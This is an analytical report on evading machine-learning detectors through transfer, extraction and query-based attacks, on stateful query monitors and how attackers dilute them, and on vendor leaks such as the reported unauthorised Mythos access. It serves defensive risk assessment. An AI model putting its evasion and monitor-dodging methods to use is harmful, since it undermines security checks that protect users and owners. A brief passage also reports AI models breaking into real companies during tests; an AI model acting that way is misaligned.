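Hidost's developers had tried to evade it themselves. The strongest attack they could think of, which only added content to files, raised the number of malicious files it missed from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But more than a quarter of the versions that Xu and colleagues got past Hidost (761 of 2,859) also used only additions. The developers' failure was therefore weak evidence that other attackers would fail.

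The attacker in this study had some advantages. The detectors returned exact scores, never changed, and answered up to 960 queries per file in each run. Xu and colleagues also knew roughly what kind of features to disturb and chose their edits accordingly. They thought hiding the scores might make their method infeasible.

But they doubted that hiding scores would be enough, because an attacker could practise on a different detector. For 388 of the 500 files (77.6%), versions made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, without any queries to PDFrate. In the other direction, this worked for only two files. The edits needed to fool Hidost also changed the properties that PDFrate measured, while the edits that fooled PDFrate had little effect on Hidost's features. Both detectors are long out of date, and newer attacks don't need scores.

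### Recent attacks on malware detectors

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, attacked seven research detectors for Android malware, each of which returned only a verdict. Their program could make up to 20 queries per malicious app. It first practised on a surrogate detector trained on different apps, where it learned a general strategy for choosing changes and deciding when a file was worth submitting. It then used that strategy on new malware and an unfamiliar detector. All the changes came from a library of code fragments taken from harmless apps. For comparison, the researchers also ran an attacker that picked changes from the library at random.

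| Attacker | Malicious apps that evaded the target | Average queries per app |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 59.4% | 10.4 |
| Learned strategy, all surrogates | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Learned strategy, matched surrogates | 96.6% | 3.6 |

A matched surrogate was the same type of model as the target, used the same features and came from the same training period. The middle row averages 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, only 42 of which were matched. The difference between the last two rows roughly measures what disclosure adds. An attacker who learned the model type, features and training period from a vendor would evade the detector about 18 percentage points more often and need about four fewer queries per app. That is a real gain, but the attacker would already get nearly four in five apps past the detector without this information.

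These were research models, and nobody was watching for suspicious queries. The success rate also depended on how McFadden and colleagues defined malware. It rose from 78.8% to 94.1% when they required four VirusTotal scanners, rather than two, to flag an app.

The evidence for commercial scanners is more mixed. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) altered 100 malicious Android apps, using up to 10 VirusTotal queries per app. On average, 27% of the roughly 70 scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Simply signing an app with a new certificate, which changes the file's digital fingerprint but not its code, lowered the rate from 27% to 22%. More than a third of the drop therefore needed no feedback from the scanners. About nine scanners still flagged the average altered app, so the attack did not make the apps generally undetectable.

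Each scanner on VirusTotal gives only a verdict, but the number of scanners that flag a file works like a score from 0 to 70, which is how Scano and colleagues used it. A company that hides its scores but lets a public site show its verdict beside its competitors' gives attackers some of the information it was hiding.

Against research detectors that returned scores, the same attack succeeded 96% of the time on one collection of apps and 85% on another, again within 10 queries. Scano and colleagues ran 50 of the altered apps on a real phone and confirmed that 46 still behaved as before, compared with 28 of 50 for an earlier attack. They argue that many published success rates are too high because researchers checked only that an altered app would install and start.

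In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 11 Windows antivirus products that returned only verdicts. They submitted altered copies of malicious files to find which parts each product reacted to. On average, this took 66.5 queries and under two seconds per file. For 93% of the files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes.

Such a small number suggests that the products were mostly matching fixed patterns, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same. A machine-learning detector that bases its result on the whole file may be harder to map. The study also tested only scans of files at rest. Many antivirus products monitor what a program does once it runs, and a file that passes the scan may still be detected then.

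Some products resist evasion much better than others. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that automatic malware generators could not consistently evade most of ten leading antivirus products, although other products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. On Android, by contrast, Scano and colleagues found that some major scanners missed most of their altered apps. An average over 70 scanners is weak evidence about any one of them, so an owner would have to test its own scanner.

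### Copying the detector

In model extraction, an attacker uses queries to build a surrogate model rather than to disguise one particular file. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) is an early account. With the invented detector, an attacker can submit the unaltered file, submit it again with each of the ten features added separately, and convert the scores to log-odds. Subtracting the unaltered file's log-odds from each of the others gives the weight of the added feature, so 11 queries reveal all ten weights. Few real detectors are this simple, and many return only rounded scores or verdicts. In those cases, the attacker collects many answers and trains a model to reproduce them.

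*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) recounts two cases in which researchers evaded a commercial detector by training a copy of it on its outputs. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security found that the email security company Proofpoint, which had not disclosed how its spam model worked, was writing the model's outputs into the headers of the emails it scanned. They sent many emails through the system, trained a copy of the model on the results, and used the copy to design messages that evaded the original. In the other case, researchers at Kaspersky attacked their own company's malware detector. They assumed the attacker was an ordinary user who could submit a file's features and get back a verdict, and the copy they trained on those verdicts also allowed them to evade the original.

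The most recent and largest of these tests covered 11 antivirus products. Yang and colleagues trained a copy of each product, and the copies gave the same verdict as the originals 97.4% of the time. When they used the copies to choose how to modify malware, an average of 83.8% of it evaded the real products. After seven months of updates to the products, agreement between the copies and the originals had fallen by only 1.6%.

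Building the copies took far more queries than disguising one file. Yang and colleagues trained them on about 100,000 malicious files. If the average of 66.5 queries per file applies to each product separately, they needed about 6.7 million queries per product. A product's owner should notice that many queries if the product runs on the owner's servers, but may never learn of them if it runs on the attacker's computer.

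High agreement does not guarantee that a copy is useful for evasion. Two models can agree on nearly all ordinary files for different reasons, and evasion depends on those reasons. Yang and colleagues point out that adding harmless-looking content to a file may fool a copy while the product still finds the pattern it detects. A tiny change may also remove that pattern and get the file past the product, while the copy, which has learned only general resemblance, still flags it. The researchers trained their copies to predict both the verdict and which parts of a file mattered, and the copies found 85% of those parts.

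A surrogate can also be useful without being a faithful copy. Hidost wasn't designed to imitate PDFrate, yet it worked as a surrogate for 77.6% of the files in the 2016 study. The surrogate needs to respond to the same changes as the target, and agreement on unaltered files is a poor guide to whether it does. Fidelity matters even less if the attacker can still query the target, since the attacker can use a few real verdicts to correct the surrogate's mistakes. In tests by McFadden and colleagues, attacks that carried over a strategy learned on a surrogate and then queried the target succeeded 82% more often than attacks that carried over the finished files.

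### Attacks without queries

An attacker can also make adversarial examples on a surrogate and submit each one to the target only once, so the owner sees no practice attempts and a cap on queries makes no difference. Serrano and colleagues tested this kind of attack on five deepfake detectors. In the hardest case for the attacker, the surrogate had a different architecture from the target, and the images came from a collection that none of the detectors had trained on. The strongest attack still succeeded 66.7% of the time, and the other two 49.2% and 51.5%.

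Those figures probably exaggerate what an uninformed attacker could do. The surrogates shared the targets' training data, and every mistake on an attacked image counted as a success, even though the detectors did worse on the unfamiliar collection even without an attack (an average AUC of about 0.80, compared with 0.95 on familiar material). On the unfamiliar images, the strongest attack did no better when the surrogate and target shared an architecture (65.1%) than when they did not. If the attack had caused most of the errors, a closer surrogate should have helped, so a good part of the 66.7% probably consists of images the detectors would have misjudged anyway. However, Mamede and colleagues warn that tests with one surrogate at a time can substantially understate a detector's vulnerability.

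Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on adversarial examples from all three attacks and all five architectures, with mixed results. For surrogates of a different architecture, retraining reduced average attack success on familiar images from 68.7% to 6.2%, but on the unfamiliar collection the average was 55.8% before and 57.0% after. An owner who tests a retrained detector only on familiar kinds of images could therefore believe the problem is solved when attacks using other images still succeed.

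### What the owner can notice and limit

Owners don't have to answer every query. Each query takes the attacker time or money, and making many of them may expose the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues argue that research on evasion has neglected this defence, because studies usually allow the attacker unlimited, unmonitored queries. Real systems sometimes allow this too. In 2018, two fraudsters used deepfaked faces to get past the facial recognition in China's tax system and issue false invoices, and the app apparently let them retry without limit or penalty.

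Eykholt and colleagues tested how visible an attacker's preparations are by running attacks on a small image classifier, 100 times in each condition. Without monitoring, every attack succeeded. An attacker who saw only scores needed 63 queries on average, or 72 if the classifier had been trained on adversarial examples. An attacker with the weights needed an average of 7 and 21, respectively.

The queries were easy to spot because each was almost identical to the one before. Eykholt and colleagues added three simple monitors, one at a time, which compared each new query with the last 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them. Depending on the monitor and the classifier, the monitors caught the attacker who lacked the weights in 66 to 92 of 100 attempts, after an average of 17 to 34 queries.

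The monitors also caught 51 to 94 of 100 attempts by the attacker who had the weights, but only because the experiment made that attacker work on the live system. Someone with a copy of the model can work in private and submit only the finished result, which deprives the owner of the warning that earlier queries would have given. The comparison of 63 queries with 7 therefore understates how much the weights help an attacker. A copy made by extraction gives the same advantage once it is finished, and Eykholt and colleagues concede that an attacker could train one with ordinary-looking queries that would not set off the alarm.

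An attacker can also hide among harmless queries. In the experiment, adding more of them to the attack on the hardened classifier reduced the number of attempts caught from 87 to 67 in 100, and with enough of them the attacker almost always succeeded. This makes the attack slower and more expensive. The attacker must also guess how far back the monitor looks, and guessing too low sets off the alarm. A vendor who knew the monitor's settings could remove the guesswork.

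Attackers who spread their queries over many accounts force the owner to compare queries across all users, which could produce false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues ran one of the monitors, Blacklight, on 117,577 photographs of landmarks and got no false alarms. Those were separate photographs, but real users often submit near-copies of the same picture. When *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested Blacklight on harmless queries that resembled one another, Blacklight could not distinguish them from an attack. The paper's own monitor identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on one set of images and 45 on another. Attacks have also improved. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes one that uses only verdicts and that Blacklight never detected.

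Attacks that need few queries may be a bigger problem for monitors than disguised ones. The monitors in these studies needed about 17 to 45 queries to recognise an attack on an image model. McFadden and colleagues needed an average of 7.4 queries per app, and Scano and colleagues needed 10 or fewer for most of theirs. Images and apps are too different for a direct comparison, but a malware monitor would have to react within a handful of submissions. A cap on queries would also have to be low. A cap of 50 would nearly always stop the blind attacker with a 0.1% chance per copy, but it would not have stopped McFadden and colleagues, who never used more than 20.

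Query limits work better against extraction, which needs many more answers, and against attackers who lose something each time they fail. The owner can respond to a flagged submission by blocking the account or asking a person to investigate. Eykholt and colleagues cite an attack that was designed to trigger as few flags as possible but still triggered a few hundred, which they consider plenty to alert a defender. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest giving each outside party a fixed number of queries. In their hypothetical example, an owner notices a sudden rise in traffic from a newspaper's account, realises that someone has stolen the password, and locks the account.

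Some detectors don't show outsiders their verdicts. A company that scans its own network for intruders has no reason to share the results with them, so an attacker may have to infer them from indirect signs, such as malware that stops reporting back. Eykholt and colleagues make this point about a 2023 paper on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. The paper assumed that a doctor or nurse could obtain the model and know at least 30% of a week's record accesses, which would be about 25,000, but Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would observe about 140. They also thought that an attacker would need help from the IT staff to get the model. A vendor's knowledge could therefore supply nearly everything an attacker lacks against a detector like the hospital's, whereas with a public malware scanner it adds to what the attacker can already learn by querying it.

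## How a shared copy or a vendor's knowledge reaches attackers

A vendor's knowledge makes evasion easier only if it reaches someone who wants to evade the detector. It can get there unintentionally, such as when a customer takes apart the vendor's product, an intruder breaks into the vendor's network, or an outsider uses an employee's login. An employee may also pass information on deliberately, or a government may require the vendor to report what it has learned. Attackers gain more from some routes than from others. Someone who takes the product apart may recover the detector's weights, while someone using an employee's login may only be able to submit queries.

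Researchers have published detailed accounts of detectors they took apart. Evidence about breaches and misused access comes mostly from press reports and short company statements, and most of it concerns software other than detectors.

### Taking a copy apart

In 2016, Google's Chrome browser had more than a billion users, and every copy contained a phishing filter. Liang, Su and colleagues recovered most of the filter's rules from the browser and used them to evade it, as they described in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*.

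Chrome first compared a page's address with Google's lists of known phishing and malware sites. If the address was on neither list, the filter scored the page on the user's computer. Like the invented example with ten features, the filter was a logistic detector with a threshold of 0.5, but it had 2,130 scoring rules. Each rule had a weight, and all but one depended on one to four features of the page, such as a phrase in its text or part of its address. When a page scored 0.5 or more, Chrome asked Google's servers to check the address before blocking the page. Chrome did not request this check for pages with lower scores, so an attacker who evaded the copy of the filter in the browser also avoided further analysis on Google's servers.

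Google had tried to hide the features by storing only their hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer can easily calculate from text but cannot practically turn back into that text. Chrome hashed the features of each page and looked for matches with the stored codes, so it never needed a readable list. The weights were not hashed, and Liang and colleagues read them from the browser's memory while it ran.

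The hashes failed because the hidden text was easy to guess. Anyone can hash a guess and check the result against the stored hashes, and most of the features were ordinary phrases or parts of web addresses. Liang and colleagues hashed large public collections of both. They recovered 292 of the 432 hidden phrases in less than nine hours by hashing text in seven languages, and further guessing raised the total to 375. Altogether, they recovered 815 of the filter's 1,009 features, including all the features in 1,807 rules (84.8%) and some of the features in another 196 (9.2%). The remaining 127 rules (6.0%) stayed completely hidden.

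They then used the recovered rules to alter 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public site that tracks phishing addresses. All 100 got past the latest version of Chrome, whether the researchers added features with negative weights or removed features with positive ones. Removal took at most five changes per page. Adding six phrases to an imitation of Chase Bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784, or from about 6.6 to −1.0 in log-odds. The attacks succeeded even though 15 per cent of the rules were still partly or wholly unknown.

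Google's developers had argued that a phisher could not disguise a page from their server-side detector while keeping it both useful and convincing. Liang and colleagues showed that this was not true of the filter in the browser, because someone who knew the rules could add text that visitors would not see. Of the defenses they considered, longer phrases would defeat blind guessing, but an attacker could still find them in collections of real web pages. Closing the source code or scrambling the program would slow analysis, but people who control a computer can always watch what a program does on it. Liang and colleagues concluded that protecting a detector on the user's machine was an open problem. They evaded the filter in an experiment and do not report that criminals did the same.

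Much of Chrome's source code is public, which helped Liang and colleagues. Cylance's antivirus product was closed, and its model was a neural network, but the security firm Skylight Cyber still found a way past it in 2019. In an account reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Skylight said it had analysed the product and found a bias towards a particular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. When Skylight added text from the game to malicious files, the product accepted most of them. Skylight could exploit this one exception without reconstructing the model as fully as Liang and colleagues had.

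Skylight and Cylance disagreed about how well the method worked. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a security notice from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a success rate of about 85% in Skylight's tests and 50% in Cylance's. Cylance also disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". CERT/CC considered the attack easy at either rate because an unskilled attacker could use it without rewriting any malware.

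Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight published its findings on 18 July without warning Cylance first. Three days later, Cylance automatically sent customers an update that removed the features easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence on the score. Skylight said at the time that the method still worked on the home edition, and that Skylight could not verify Cylance's statement that the business edition was fixed.

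CERT/CC expected the update to stop the published method but not every similar one. It thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade the model, because people had already deceived similar neural networks in other fields. It also expected Skylight's way of finding the features to work on other companies' products. CERT/CC did not report any criminal use of the bypass in its notice.

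Apple lost control of a copy of its NeuralHash model before the planned detector went into service. In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service for known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash turns an image into a perceptual hash, a short code that should stay the same when someone resizes or slightly edits the image. The planned system would have compared this code with those of known illegal images. On 18 August, a Reddit user with the pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar announced that the model was already in iOS 14.3 under disguised names, and that they had exported it to a standard format (quoted in iClarified, *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3*, 2021).

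Other people quickly began testing it. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* describes how Cory Cornelius used the extracted model to construct two images with the same hash. The author was not surprised and thought this changed little. Researchers then tried to evade the model. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that altering an image could change its hash, with or without the use of gradients. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, evaded the model without access to its parameters. This kind of attack still requires a way to calculate hashes for chosen images, which anyone with a working copy has.

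According to 9to5Mac, Apple replied that the extracted model was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never intended to keep the algorithm secret. Apple also kept its database of hashes of illegal images from outsiders. This made it harder to create a harmless image that would trigger a match, but it did little to prevent evasion, because someone hiding an image only has to change that image's hash.

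Apple never deployed the planned scanner, so criminals had nothing to evade. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) attributes Apple's decision to abandon it to criticism from privacy groups, whose main fear was that someone could add other images to the database. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel) reports that NeuralHash, the scanner's model, is still on all Apple devices and that its current purpose is undisclosed.

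All these analyses took skilled people time, but AI may reduce the time needed. In *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps describes using an AI agent to work out what an installed security product detects.

### One engine in many products

Licensing the same detector to many firms gives attackers more places to find a copy and more to gain from studying it. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, an older perceptual hash for finding images of child sexual abuse, is widely shared. Microsoft gives it free to qualifying technology companies and non-profit organisations, and has supplied it to police mainly through developers of forensic software. Muffett's *PseudoDNA* lists Google, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok among PhotoDNA's users.

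Microsoft has never officially released the PhotoDNA algorithm or a program that runs it, according to Athalye, who built a tool that partly reconstructs images from their hashes. But other people worked out the algorithm from public documents, and a compiled copy leaked in 2021. The copy came from installers for forensic software, a kind of product for which Microsoft had supplied PhotoDNA. Hawkes and colleagues report that attacks followed soon after the leak. In one, researchers slightly altered images so that their hashes no longer matched.

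PhotoDNA is therefore the closest public example of a detector that outsiders learned to evade after a copy escaped from a licensed product, but the example has limits. Researchers showed the evasion, and they need not have broken any firm's security, since installers are meant for distribution. The public documents would also have given a determined attacker much of the same information, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found weaknesses in PhotoDNA without using any knowledge of its design.

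Sharing the hashes of illegal images creates a risk besides evasion, since someone who stole them from a platform could partly reconstruct the images and harm the people in them. Hawkes and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct pictures from four kinds of perceptual hash, including PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015 and used only 1,000 celebrity photographs. The reconstructions were imperfect but showed hair, face shape and other identifiable features.

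A shared engine helps an attacker most when they want to spread the same material on every platform. Suppose an altered image has a 30% chance of getting past any one of ten platforms. If all ten use the same engine with the same settings, the image has a 30% chance of getting past all of them. If they use ten detectors that fail independently, that chance is about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). But an attacker who needs only one platform to accept the image does better against the ten different detectors, because the chance that at least one misses it is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) rather than 30%. These differences would be smaller in practice, because adversarial examples often transfer between detectors, so real detectors do not fail independently.

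A shared engine is also slow to replace. Every licensee has to install the new version, and a platform that delays remains open to the old attack. If the engine uses a perceptual hash, changing the algorithm also makes the existing hashes useless. Whoever holds the original images would have to compute new hashes, and every platform would need the new database.

### Breaches and borrowed credentials

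An attacker can also gain access through a vendor's employee or computer systems, without reverse-engineering anything. This reportedly happened in April 2026 to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model. Mythos is not a detector, but Anthropic had restricted it to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that they guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers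 had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it still had access. The details of how it got in therefore come from Bloomberg's source, who backed them up with screenshots and a live demonstration.

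The group needed both the contractor's credentials to enter the environment and knowledge of the naming habits to work out where to look. A company might not think of its model names as secret. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness", since it involved a contractor, predictable addresses and shared credentials.

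The reports describe people using Mythos, not copying its weights. Someone who did the same with a detector could submit queries as the vendor, and the owner would see them coming from a trusted account and might not notice anything wrong. In Leibowicz and colleagues' hypothetical example, a sudden rise in traffic revealed a stolen password, but the Mythos group reportedly built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity tasks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains this as an attempt to avoid Anthropic's attention. An attacker testing altered files through a malware vendor's account could similarly hide among the many malicious files the vendor already submits.

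### Partners who pass information on

The best-documented leak by a trusted security vendor concerns flaws in Microsoft's software. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of such flaws so they can update their own products, and each company signs a non-disclosure agreement.

In March 2012, Microsoft released a fix for one of these flaws, and two days later it learned that code to exploit it was public. The code could make a computer stop responding, but Microsoft knew of no public code that could take control of one. Wee (2012) wrote for Microsoft in *Proof-of-Concept Code Available for MS12-020* that the code's details appeared to match what the company had given its partners. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech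 Technologies, had broken its agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft removed the company from the programme and strengthened its own controls.

Microsoft could punish the partner under the agreement but could not make the code private again. Customers were safe from this code once they installed the fix. After a similar leak, the owner of a detector would have to retrain it and could not be sure the new version had lost the old weaknesses.

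Microsoft restricted the programme again in July 2025, after attackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to break into organisations. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft had investigated whether a leak from the programme led to the attacks. The restrictions apply to companies in countries, such as China, that require them to report software flaws to the government. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*, these companies now receive a general written description when Microsoft releases a fix, instead of code that demonstrates the flaw. Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) describes the connection between the leak and the attacks as believed, not established.

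A non-disclosure agreement does not help much if the law requires a vendor to tell its government what it knows. Such a vendor could pass on a detector's weaknesses without hacking anyone or acting in bad faith. An owner who checks only a vendor's security and honesty would miss this risk.

The same concern was behind a dispute over ArcSight, a security product that the Pentagon used to monitor its networks. ArcSight collected activity records from computers and searched them for suspicious patterns, such as many failed logins within a few seconds. In 2016, its owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), let the Russian company Echelon inspect ArcSight's source code on behalf of a Russian defence agency. HPE needed the review to sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector. Reuters revealed the arrangement in a report that Fortune published as *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System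 Used by Pentagon* (2017).

HPE said it closely supervised the review at its own site outside Russia and that no code left the building. Critics replied that a reviewer could find weaknesses and remember them without taking a copy. Greg Martin, who had worked on ArcSight's security design, said the review gave an adversary potential ways to attack the product. Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, confirmed that he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but said he told the developer first and got its permission. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security analysts, pointed out that an attacker would still have to get through the military's other defences. Nobody Reuters interviewed knew of a hack that the review had made possible.

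Other companies were already restricting source-code reviews. Symantec had stopped accepting government-mandated reviews in early 2016. McAfee had also let Echelon examine its code, at a McAfee site where Echelon could not copy it, but ended such reviews in 2017. Fortune's *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017) reports that McAfee had no evidence that the reviews had caused a security problem. Micro Focus, which bought ArcSight in September 2017, said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive's approval.

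The Pentagon did not know about the ArcSight review because HPE had not told the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, and the contracts did not require HPE to do so. US senator Shaheen (2017) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk, and Congress passed a disclosure requirement in 2018. The Pentagon did not propose rules to implement it until November 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule* (2024). Steptoe's *DoD Proposes New Rules Requiring Disclosure of Foreign Access to Software Code* says suppliers would have to report whether they had let a foreign government or person review relevant code since August 2013.

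A bank that licenses a fraud detector may not know which other firms have inspected it. If the detector's owner bought it from another company, the owner may not know either. When Reuters asked about ArcSight's earlier reviews, the head of the division said he could not comment on what had happened before he took the job that year.

### How the risk grows with the number of vendors

The chance that at least one vendor leaks grows with the number of vendors, even when each is fairly safe. If each of *n* vendors has a chance *p* of leaking in any year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *y* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿʸ. The table uses an invented yearly chance of 2% per vendor.

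| Vendors | At least one leak in one year | At least one leak in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 20 | 33% | 70% |

Halving the number of vendors from ten to five reduces the three-year chance from 45% to 26%. Keeping all ten but halving each one's yearly chance to 1% has almost the same effect. An owner who cannot improve its vendors' security can therefore lower the risk about as much by sharing with fewer of them.

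The number of people with access can be much larger than the number of vendors. About 40 companies had access to Mythos, and David Lindner, a security chief interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought this probably meant thousands of people. He considered a leak nearly inevitable. If 2,000 people had access, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of misusing or losing it, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be 86%. That rate is invented, but the example shows why an owner should ask how many employees at each vendor can access the detector.

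Vendors often rely on the same suppliers, so the independence assumption is unrealistic. According to Tom's Hardware, a breach at Mercor began with LiteLLM, an open-source tool. A problem in a widely used tool can expose many firms at once, however carefully each chose its staff.

Suppose ten vendors each have their own independent risk and also share one supplier, which has a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes all ten. The effect on the totals depends on whether the original 2% already included the supplier's risk.

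| Assumption | At least one vendor leaks in a year | All ten leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent risks of 2% | 18.3% | Almost never |
| Supplier accounts for about half of each vendor's 2% | 10.5% | 1% |
| Supplier's 1% comes on top of each vendor's 2% | 19.1% | 1% |

In the middle row, the shared supplier makes a leak less likely overall because several vendors tend to leak at the same time, so the simple formula would overstate the chance of a leak. In both of the lower rows, though, all ten vendors could realistically leak at once.

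If all ten vendors hold the same copy of the detector, ten leaks may be little worse than one, since an attacker needs only one copy. Simultaneous leaks are much worse than a single leak when the vendors know different things about the detector. A tester may know which altered files it misses, an auditor its architecture, and a data supplier its training data. An attacker who breached a supplier that all three use could combine this information. The Mythos group reportedly combined information from separate firms in a similar way, although no single breach had exposed it all.

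One testing firm's mistake in 2026 shows how a shared vendor can affect several owners at once. During cybersecurity tests in May, AI models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, later confirmed that all the break-ins were part of the same issue. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test environment connected to the internet. Four companies that looked independent had all relied on the same vendor's setup, although nobody leaked or evaded a detector.

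A 45% chance of a leak raises the chance of evasion by less than 45 percentage points, because the leaked information may never reach an attacker or may be out of date when it does, and attackers may have been able to evade the detector anyway. In the Android malware study by McFadden and colleagues, a closely matched surrogate raised attackers' success rate by about 18 percentage points. If a leak gave attackers the same advantage, the 45% chance of one would raise their expected success rate by about 8 percentage points by the end of the third year. The gain could be much larger for a detector that outsiders cannot query, like the one for hospital records.

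### Whether a vendor's access has led to evasion

The public cases document different parts of the path from a vendor to an attacker.

| Case | Did restricted information or access get out? | Did anyone evade a detector? | Was a vendor's authorised access involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome phishing filter, 2016 | Yes, from the browser | Yes, researchers | No |
| Cylance, 2019 | Yes, from the product | Yes, researchers | No |
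| NeuralHash, 2021 | Yes, from Apple's software | Only researchers testing the model | No |
| PhotoDNA, 2021 onwards | Yes, as compiled code | Yes, researchers | Indirectly, through licensed software |
| Microsoft's partners, 2012 | Yes | No, the leak concerned a software flaw | Yes |
| Microsoft's partners, 2025 | Suspected | No, the attacks exploited software flaws | Suspected |
| ArcSight, 2016 | No known leak | No known evasion | Yes, for the review |
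| Mythos, 2026 | Yes, reportedly | No, Mythos is not a detector | Yes, reportedly |

None of these cases shows a vendor's authorised access leading to criminal evasion of a detector. The closest are PhotoDNA and Microsoft's 2012 leak. Researchers used code from licensed software to study evasion of PhotoDNA. In the Microsoft case, a partner broke its agreement and attack code became public, but the code exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software and did not help anyone evade a detector.

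The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such leak has happened. A company that discovers one has little reason to publicise it, and many companies would never find out. When a detector misses a malicious file, the owner usually cannot tell whether the attacker had inside information, practised on a surrogate or was lucky. Microsoft could trace the 2012 leak partly because the attack code matched what it had given its partners, but a file altered with the help of a leaked detector need not contain anything from the leaked copy.

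## Whether secrecy protects a detector, and how much

A leak harms a detector's owner only if the leaked information was protecting the detector. Nineteenth-century cryptographers faced a similar problem and concluded that a good cipher should not need a secret design. Their rule less clearly suits detectors, because a detector usually has no part that works like a cipher's key.

### Kerckhoffs's rule and the reason for it

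In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Soldiers wrote and read messages with codebooks, which an enemy could capture. His second rule was that a cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. His third allowed one secret, the key, which users had to be able to remember without notes and change whenever they liked. In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Hall and colleagues cite both versions in their argument about AI.

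The rule makes sense because an army can replace a captured key the same day. If it loses a machine with a secret design, it has to invent, build and distribute another, and the enemy can read its messages until it does. A design is also harder to keep secret, since everyone who builds, repairs or operates the machine learns part of it. Kerckhoffs wanted security to depend only on a secret that was small and easy to replace, but he did not ask anyone to publish a design.

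This advice assumes that a strong cipher is available. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001), a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, noted that the widely used RSA cipher could become weak if mathematicians learned to factor very large numbers. Hiding and deception would then matter more, because users would have no fundamentally strong algorithm to rely on. Owners of detectors are already in a similar position. In the deepfake studies by Mamede and Serrano and their colleagues, attackers with the weights succeeded more than 99% of the time.

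### Why weights make a poor key

A cipher's design is separate from its key, but a detector's weights serve as both. They determine how the detector evaluates every input, and they are also the main thing an outside attacker lacks.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers who test defences against adversarial examples. It allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any of it by querying the system.

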